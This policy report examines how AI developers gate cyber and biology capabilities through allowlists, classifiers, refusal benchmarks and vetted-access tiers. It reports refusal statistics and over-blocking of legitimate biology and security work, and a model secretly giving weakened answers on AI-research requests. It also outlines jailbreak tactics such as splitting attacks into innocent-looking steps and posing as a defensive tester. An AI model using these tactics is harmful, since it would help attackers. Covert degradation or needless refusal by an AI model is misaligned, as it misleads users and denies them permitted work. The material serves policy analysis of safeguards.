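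By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the developer 90 days to fix it before making it public, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. A lead of 6 to 12 months covers two to four of those 90-day periods. It also matters who gets the lead, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every user who installs the update benefits, including those outside Glasswing. A short allowlist can therefore achieve far more in software than in, say, vaccine research, where admitting one laboratory does little to help the others.

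So far the forecast looks too slow for Anthropic's closest rival. According to CX Today, AISI had reported by about the time of the June expansion, within about two months of the Glasswing announcement, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level. OpenAI was already offering banks a version for cybersecurity. It is too early to judge the forecast for "many" companies, because the 6-to-12-month window only opened in December 2026. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate an eight-month lag for open-weight models, which would also put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview at around December.

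OpenAI's quick match weakens the idea that Anthropic alone could decide how long the defenders' head start would last. It did not end the head start, since OpenAI can also screen its users and block their requests. Other evidence suggests that the capability was less exclusive than the April announcement implied. In June VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security firm AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. By November, 1,654 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates. If other defenders can find a flaw while it waits for review, attackers can too.

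Defenders could use only part of the time they were given, which is a harder problem for the argument. Large companies with paid security teams probably used it well, though the evidence comes mostly from them and Anthropic. Volunteers who maintain open-source software mostly couldn't keep up. By comparison, business customers described in the May report used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could do this mostly because they were fixing their own code and had staff to do it. An extra engineer would therefore have helped many defenders more than access to the restricted model.

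Anthropic has more or less conceded that the head start fell short. When it launched a larger programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Releasing the model to everyone in April would not necessarily have been better, because many more attackers could have used it while the same shortage of people to write patches remained.

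### Who was left out

Anthropic's selection favoured organisations whose software many others use, which tends to mean large American companies. A small open-source project with one unpaid maintainer may be just as important to the internet. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, and since October they have been able to request free scans. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the scanning service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For the maintainers who are struggling most, scans would do little but add to their backlog. Anthropic has published the service's selection criteria, such as exposure to remote attacks and the number of other projects that depend on the code, in more detail than it did for Glasswing.

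The project also left out most countries. All the launch partners that Anthropic named were American, and the company argued in its announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so a ministry in a non-allied country had little reason to expect an invitation. A hospital in Nairobi still benefits when Mozilla fixes Firefox, but it gets no help with the patient-records system that a local firm wrote for it. Attackers with a comparable model could search that system for flaws.

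Access could also give members a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and could test them with a model that smaller competitors couldn't use. JPMorganChase had access from the start, while banks in Britain and elsewhere still didn't have it in June. Competition between developers reduced this advantage somewhat, because some of those banks could use OpenAI's model.

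Anthropic published no procedure for excluded organisations to challenge their exclusion, whereas even a company on the US Entity List can ask to be removed. Most organisations outside Glasswing had no refusal to dispute, because Anthropic had not approached them.

Anthropic estimated in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and it does not claim that Glasswing's 200 organisations are enough. Counting participants exaggerates the loss from excluding the rest, but if the estimate means at least 200,000, Glasswing admitted no more than one in a thousand of those who needed the model.

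Anthropic gave two reasons for not moving faster. It said that its partners needed more help fixing flaws than finding them, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. The second reason is hard for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic would be blamed for a disaster and was also judging whether its own safeguards were ready. It promised to expand the project, and had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such work. Later in June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, but blocked the cybersecurity work that most of those hundreds of thousands would have wanted Mythos for.

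## Claude Fable 5 and usage policies: blocking listed uses of a public model

Anyone can open an account and use Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic has to find the forbidden requests among all the others. It publishes a usage policy that lists banned uses and trains the model to refuse them. Safety classifiers block many requests that the model would otherwise answer, and a weaker model answers those instead. Anthropic also monitors traffic for misuse and closes accounts.

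### What the policies forbid

In September 2025, Anthropic added a section on breaking into computers to its *Usage Policy*. The company's *Usage policy update* (2025) gives the growing abilities of AI agents as the reason. The section lists eight kinds of activity, including exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's permission, writing malware, and building tools to compromise many systems at once. It exempts lawful security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test.

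OpenAI's *Usage policies* cover the same uses in one clause, which bans breaking into or damaging other people's systems and property and gives "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example.

The two companies' biology rules differ in a similar way. OpenAI bans developing, acquiring or using weapons, including biological ones. Anthropic does too, and also bans modifying biological agents to change their lethality, ability to spread, or resistance to detection and treatment. This second ban overlaps heavily with the seven experimental results in the 2012 US research policy. Read literally, it would cover a vaccine researcher who weakens a virus, although the clause appears under a heading about weapons.

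Anthropic's longer list gives users a better idea of what is forbidden, while OpenAI's general wording is more likely to cover a method that nobody has thought of. OpenAI dated its text 29 October 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, records the same wording almost a year later in *OpenAI Usage Policies*. Models became much better at hacking over that year, but a ban on malicious activity covers new techniques without an update.

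Both denylists allow exceptions. OpenAI forbids national security and intelligence uses unless it has reviewed and approved them, and Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with government customers.

The usage policy's rules depend on purpose and permission, which a model usually can't check, so Anthropic's classifiers enforce a broader list, organised by subject. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks. According to the usage policy, which permits much of this work, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules.

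### How Anthropic enforces the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes two stages of screening for requests such as writing an exploit. First, a probe screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the conversation, and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model, the classifier, then examines only the flagged conversations. The system combines the results of both stages to decide whether to block the request.

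The classifier learns from examples which content to block. For biology, staff write what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of rules that separates allowed content from blocked content. They create training examples from those rules and retrain the classifier on them. For cybersecurity, Anthropic starts with examples of forbidden exchanges and adds attacks that its own automated testers generate.

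If the system blocks the exploit request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model. For cybersecurity, that model is Claude Opus 4.8. Blocked biology requests also went to Opus 4.8 at launch, but Anthropic later switched them to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as useful to a hacker as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently blocked Fable 5.1 in every cyber test. A programmer whose harmless request gets blocked still receives an answer, though probably a worse one.

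The classifiers work alongside the model's own training. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the model gave a harmless response to 94.7% of them. With the standing instructions Anthropic gives it on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, that figure rose to 99.5%, and the model refused 0.3% of benign requests on sensitive subjects.

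A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a developer needs both layers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tried an early version with its biology classifiers switched off, on tasks that involved evading DNA synthesis screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says this version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the classifiers on, the system blocked every request, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the problem, but the model would have refused almost none of these requests from someone who got past the classifiers. Before the public release in November, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request.

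Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. At launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' data, partly to detect such misuse. The same rule will apply to future models of similar ability. Anthropic can warn users it suspects of breaking its usage policy, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company uses automated detection and revokes the access of people who try to use its tools to plan violence.

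### The safety margin

Requests about biology or hacking range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. If a classifier never made mistakes, Anthropic could put the boundary for blocking exactly where the dual-use requests begin. Because it does make mistakes, Anthropic moves the boundary towards the harmless end, so that a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is still gets blocked. The requests between the two positions are the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks even though it thinks they are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

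The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that makes a request look only slightly safer may get the user an answer only to something harmless.

When Anthropic reports fewer false positives, it mainly means that it blocks fewer harmless requests like those in the margin. It blocks dual-use requests intentionally and doesn't count those blocks as errors, even when the user is a virologist with an excellent reason to ask. Such blocks are false positives in the sense used in earlier sections. A smaller margin doesn't help the virologist, though vetted professionals can apply for looser limits.

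### Blocked biology questions

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its newest models had done well on real laboratory problems. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. A similar ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

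Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Because of this block, Fable 5 often refused elementary questions about health or school biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that this became a running joke, with one observer saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". More seriously, some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

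Security workers had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, all of which are defensive tasks.

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could have been much higher for some users. For example, if biologists and security staff accounted for 4% of sessions, the safeguards could have triggered in every one of their sessions while the overall rate stayed below 5%.

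Anthropic has changed the boundary several times since, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 released | Fewer than 5% of sessions affected, but almost all biology blocked |
| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier announced | More blocks on harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Biology rules rewritten | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
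| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 |

The August revision let Fable 5 interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use the model for their work.

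Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports 85% fewer biology and medical interventions for Fable 5.1. This is probably the same reduction made in August, because the system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. If so, and if the later 40% cut applies to a similar mix of questions, Fable 5.2 blocks about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did in June.

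Fable 5.1 also changed which security tasks were allowed, letting everyone look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for their software, while attackers often don't. This distinction helps least with open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

Anthropic may have lost customers because of the blocks. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Losing business this way gives a company a stronger incentive to fix false positives than to look for harmful requests it has missed.

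### The missing error rate

Anthropic mentioned false negatives in its August announcement but didn't give a rate for them. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the revision improved the tradeoff between false positives and false negatives or just blocked fewer requests of every kind.

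An invented example shows how much the missing number could matter. Suppose users send a million biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and the old classifier blocks 900,000 harmless ones. Cutting these wrongful blocks by 85% frees 765,000 requests. If each wrongful block costs the user $1 because the weaker model gives a worse answer, the revision is worth $765,000. Now suppose the new classifier also misses one more harmful request than the old one. The revision is then a mistake if answering that request does more than $765,000 of damage on average, which is a lot for ordinary crime but may not be for biological weapons.

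Anthropic does publish a detection rate for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in the company's own test set. This is reassuring about known kinds of misuse, but a company can only test for misuse it has thought of.

The best independent evidence on biology comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a paper by SecureBio researchers that describes a set of 542 test prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and sorted them into three tiers.

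| Tier | Prompts | Examples | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining dangerous live pathogens, evading DNA screening | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Each model's "refuse" score is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that it refuses, and its "permit" score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. The researchers gave every prompt to each of 52 models ten times. A response counted as a refusal if the developer's system blocked it, or if at least two of three AI graders judged that it didn't contain what the user had asked for.

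Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated on risky subjects, such as virology and biosafety. These subjects are 10 of the 24 themes in the harmless tier, so a model with a low permit score doesn't necessarily refuse ordinary biology homework at the same rate.

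SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives no score for Fable 5. The closest substitute is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. The paper reports that on 29 October, Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. A week later, it answered 56.7% of the harmless prompts, and its refusal rate on the hazardous prompts had barely changed.

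This supports Anthropic's claim that it can reduce false positives without letting much more through. The share of harmless prompts that Opus 5.5 refused fell by about 31%, reasonably close to the 40% drop in biology blocks that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 a few days later. The result also suggests that the missing false-negative rate is roughly 1%.

That estimate is probably too low for determined attackers. BioTIER's prompts are single English messages without jailbreaks, whereas someone building a weapon would disguise the request. On the other hand, the test counts any substantive answer as a failure, even a wrong one that would help nobody.

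BioTIER has also shown that companies change their safeguards after release. Marshall and colleagues tested most of the leading models in the spring and retested four of them on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's held steady. In the autumn, the score of a newer Grok model, 4.7, fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month. A safety score published at release can therefore be badly out of date by the time someone relies on it.

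The low scores also matter to the stricter companies, because someone whom Claude refuses can often get an answer elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. How much harm a refusal prevents depends on the quality of the other model's answer, which BioTIER doesn't measure.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the safety margin would have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. An attacker with only a narrow jailbreak needs a new one for each kind of task, while many attackers could use one universal jailbreak for many purposes until Anthropic fixes it.

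With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a common scale of severity. It has four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
2. how many different harmful tasks it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
4. how easily other people could find it

In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because weaker models, including some of its own, could do the same. But the US government responded with restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for over two weeks. Anthropic then trained the June classifier in the table, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more ordinary coding requests than before.

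Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. A bounty programme had produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. For Fable 5.1, one outside team spent about 74 hours trying to produce working exploits and failed with Fable alone. In four sessions, the testers eventually got a working exploit by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the decisive steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help.

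These results suggest that misusing Fable takes skill and patience. They don't rule out a universal jailbreak, because a criminal group or an intelligence agency could spend far more than 1,000 hours looking for one. Anthropic thinks making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make attacks slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch them.

### A state-sponsored group and returning customers

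The best-known failure of Anthropic's denylist came before Fable. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

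The group had told Claude it worked for a security firm running defensive tests, and had split the attack into steps that each looked innocent. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, around the time its new rules on hacking took effect. It spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

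The usage policy clearly forbade all of this, but the attackers lied about having permission. Fable's classifiers are harder to fool this way because Anthropic's broader list blocks penetration testing even by honest testers who have permission. The list does less against an attack split into small enough pieces, so monitoring across many requests still matters.

Banning a user works only if they can't easily open another account. Anthropic's policy forbids banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's, and resellers from passing on access without authorisation. But an email address and a payment card are much easier to replace than a laboratory or a shipment of chips.

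Companies in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude have used the same methods on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could easily pass for normal use. Anthropic could identify the accounts only by finding patterns that connected them.

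Subsidiaries cause the same problem as they do for export controls. In September 2025, a few weeks before the Commerce Department issued its similar affiliates rule, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic has kept its rule while the government's is suspended, but it has the same difficulty finding out who really owns a customer.

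### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also originally gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when its safeguards detected requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

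For the people it affected, this was effectively an unpublished denylist. Even a researcher who had read the paragraph could not tell whether a poor answer came from the restriction or from the model's ordinary limits. Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Hiding the restriction made it harder to evade, because a user who doesn't know that a request has triggered the safeguards has no reason to rephrase it.

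But hiding the limits also removed a check on mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems whose errors make people complain, and a user who gets a secretly weakened answer doesn't know to complain and may act on the bad advice. By contrast, companies that receive unpublished export-control letters from the US government know which sales the letters restrict.

Researchers and policy experts objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same. Making the restriction visible would not have resolved his complaint, which was about the restriction itself.

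Anthropic changed the policy the next day. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the limits visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

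## Verified access for security and biology professionals

Claude Fable 5's classifiers treat an honest penetration tester much like a criminal because they assess the request without reliable information about the person making it. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. It is an allowlist of users, as Project Glasswing was, but professionals can apply without waiting for the company to pick them.

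### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and may want either to fix the code or to break into it. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked. Willison (2026), a software developer, says the check uses a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. OpenAI invited a few organisations to use more permissive models, but still banned everyone from stealing data, creating malware, and testing systems without permission.

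On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand its own access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse security work and can analyse compiled programs. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted objective checks, automated where possible, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

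OpenAI takes open applications for its less dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the first users of the most dangerous ones. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In November, it released the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers at first, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

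The programme is now part of Daybreak, an initiative OpenAI introduced in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows what OpenAI offered in late November.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Intended work | Code review and patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
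| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | The same, plus newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue users have access to GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI has reason to be careful with the Astra models. According to its *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of its risk framework, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says it is working on looser safeguards for Blue users of Astra. Until those are available, a security researcher who works alone can't normally get looser safeguards on OpenAI's best models.

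### What the tiers unlock

At launch, OpenAI's Blue tier removed the classifiers that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals in place. The Red tier added access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

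| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue looks almost useless on this test, which consists of work that OpenAI intends for Red. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response.

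One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Penetration testers use such tools, and so do thieves who want to take over people's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The model's refusals no longer offer much protection against requests like this, so OpenAI depends mainly on vetting and monitoring.

The vetting then has to be very good. Suppose every would-be attacker applies for Red and sends requests like those in the test. If OpenAI wrongly approved 1.6% of these attackers, that group would get about as many requests completed as all the rejected attackers together would get from the public model. The comparison is crude because it ignores jailbreaks of the public model and the chance that monitoring catches the approved attackers. But it shows why an error rate that would be respectable for a classifier could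 be poor for a vetting process.

OpenAI has added controls on how approved users work. Daybreak is off by default in the settings for new models, so approved users get ordinary safeguards until they turn it on. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into products for customers, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and others can use the models in security products and client work.

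### Anthropic's three tiers

By April, Anthropic was taking applications for its Cyber Verification Program, which at first had one level of access, for Opus and Sonnet models. Cycode, a software security company that joined, said that approval unlocked dual-use work but that prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked. In October, Anthropic added the Mythos models and created three tiers. The current terms, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, are below.

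| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
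| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but now taking longer | None |

Every tier bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices. Anthropic also refuses any request that states a malicious purpose, though an attacker can leave the purpose out.

Even the lowest tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and six months later an individual bug hunter with a paid account could apply to use its successors. Anthropic limits what each tier can do with these models, so bug hunters in the lowest tier still can't use them to develop exploits. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its specialised cyber models out of its lower tier.

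Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence that an outsider can check. A penetration testing firm can offer a professional accreditation, full membership in an international association of incident response teams, or a recent CVE credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with none of these can show a year-old business registration, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

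These criteria are much clearer than Glasswing's. However, they are better evidence of competence than of good intentions, since a criminal who is good at finding flaws can also earn a CVE credit. They probably deter casual impostors more than skilled criminals, because casual impostors would have to build up a record before applying.

Some of Anthropic's criteria require more judgement. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or a third party could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI seems less wary of them, since Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* lists defence organisations and law enforcement agencies among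 Daybreak's users. Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant for Specialized Access.

### A virologist and an independent researcher

Approval for security work does not extend to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier of its cyber programme, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have separate arrangements for the life sciences. OpenAI's is for a model named GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic opened its programme in September 2026.

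Under Wybitul's proposal, each credential unlocks only certain categories of knowledge, which is more precise than approving a person for a whole field. Experts would create the categories by dividing dangerous projects into parts. For a dangerous pathogen, the parts might be obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating the equipment. Experts would judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, because it controls the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. The method fails if every part of a dangerous project is also essential to ordinary research.

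Suppose a university virologist and an independent researcher both ask Wybitul's question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

1. The system classifies the answer as high-risk pathogen biology.
2. It looks up each user's credentials. The virologist has a biosafety certificate because she works in a high-containment laboratory. The independent researcher analyses public data at home, so he has never needed one.
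3. The virologist gets the answer. The independent researcher gets a refusal and a message that names the missing certificate.

The independent researcher may know as much as the virologist and have equally good intentions. The virologist's certificate shows that she is trained and that an institution supervises her, but it shows little about why she asked. If the researcher proposed to grow the virus at home, a biosafety certificate would be an obvious requirement. For a question about published data, it is a rougher test, used mainly because few attackers are likely to have one. He could ask for the manual approval that Wybitul suggests for people who can't get certificates, but then somebody at the company would have to judge him without one.

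A company could build such a system by training a separate model for each group of users. This would be secure because the public model would lack the restricted knowledge, but the company might need dozens of models. It could also put classifiers around a single model, as Anthropic does for Fable, and have them check credentials before blocking a request. Wybitul's own idea is to store each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module inside the model. An attacker who stopped the virology module from activating to avoid detection would also lose access to the model's virology knowledge. Nobody had tested this idea when Wybitul proposed it.

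Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement if companies require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse. Honest users then lose nothing, since they can ignore the new option, but the public's safety depends on the checks. An attacker with a forged certificate may pass verification, whereas a blanket refusal would stop him. Wybitul proposes making the checks strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, but this also makes them harder for people like the independent researcher to pass.

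### Helping defenders who can't run the model

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the wider strategy of giving defenders an advantage over attackers. Under its three main approaches, a developer promotes low-risk capabilities to everyone, manages access to riskier ones, and by default denies the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. The choice of approach depends on what the model can do, how important the defender is, and whether the defender can use the model securely.

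The last two considerations often conflict. A small water utility may be critical to a town and have nobody who could run a hacking model safely. If the developer admits only mature organisations, the utility gets no access, but giving the utility the model could create a new way for attackers to get in. One solution is for a trusted firm to run the model on the utility's behalf. Anthropic allows approved firms to apply to offer this as a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude on a customer's systems and hand over a finished report or patched code. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

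Money is another obstacle. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free usage, along with technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and assistance. That could reach many organisations that would never have applied on their own, though Glasswing's experience suggests that they will also need people to fix the flaws a model finds.

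### Approvals, delays and mistakes

By September 2026, thousands of defenders in about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security. Glasswing had about 200 organisations, so open applications seem to have reached many more defenders. The comparison is loose because one company may have several workspaces and many Daybreak users probably have only Blue access.

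Neither company gives an approval rate on its programme's main help page, or says how many verified users it has caught misusing their access. Without the number of applicants, the 2,000 approvals don't show whether OpenAI accepts nearly everyone or turns most people away. They also don't show how many of those approved were attackers.

In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access, but reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. A firm planning next quarter's tests can wait two weeks, but a company under attack would need to have applied beforehand.

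Approved users still have some permitted work blocked, and both companies warn them that this may happen. Researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber complained of persistent refusals, and its 57.3% completion rate suggests that their complaints were justified.

OpenAI has also made at least one mistake in the vetting itself. On a help page from mid-November, OpenAI says it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told those users to reapply, without promising to restore their access. OpenAI doesn't say on the page whether the fault had let unqualified people in, or how many users lost access. Either way, honest users had to go through the checks again.

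Rejected applicants have limited ways to get a mistaken rejection corrected. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days and recommends that they include stronger evidence. Being able to reapply is an improvement on Glasswing, but applicants who don't know why they were refused can only guess what evidence would help.

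### Small applicants and poorer countries

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects those companies rely on can't afford them. Independent maintainers then receive reports of flaws found with other people's models. O'Shei still welcomes the head start for defenders and sees the restrictions as a practical response to a model that can write working exploits.

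Maintainers can apply to both companies as individuals for the lower tiers, which partly answers this objection. For the top tiers, they normally need an organisation behind them. Under Anthropic's rules, a researcher might get round this by setting up a company and earning a CVE credit in its name. But the company must also attest to background checks, controlled devices and restricted network connections, which is a lot of administration for one person.

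Geographic limits are harder to overcome, because a subsidy doesn't help a hospital in an ineligible country. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic's concern about compelled access could count against an honest company because of the laws where it operates. Excluding a whole country may be reasonable if its government could force companies to hand over their access, but security defenders there then have the same problem as those Glasswing left out.

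### Privacy, stolen accounts and changes of heart

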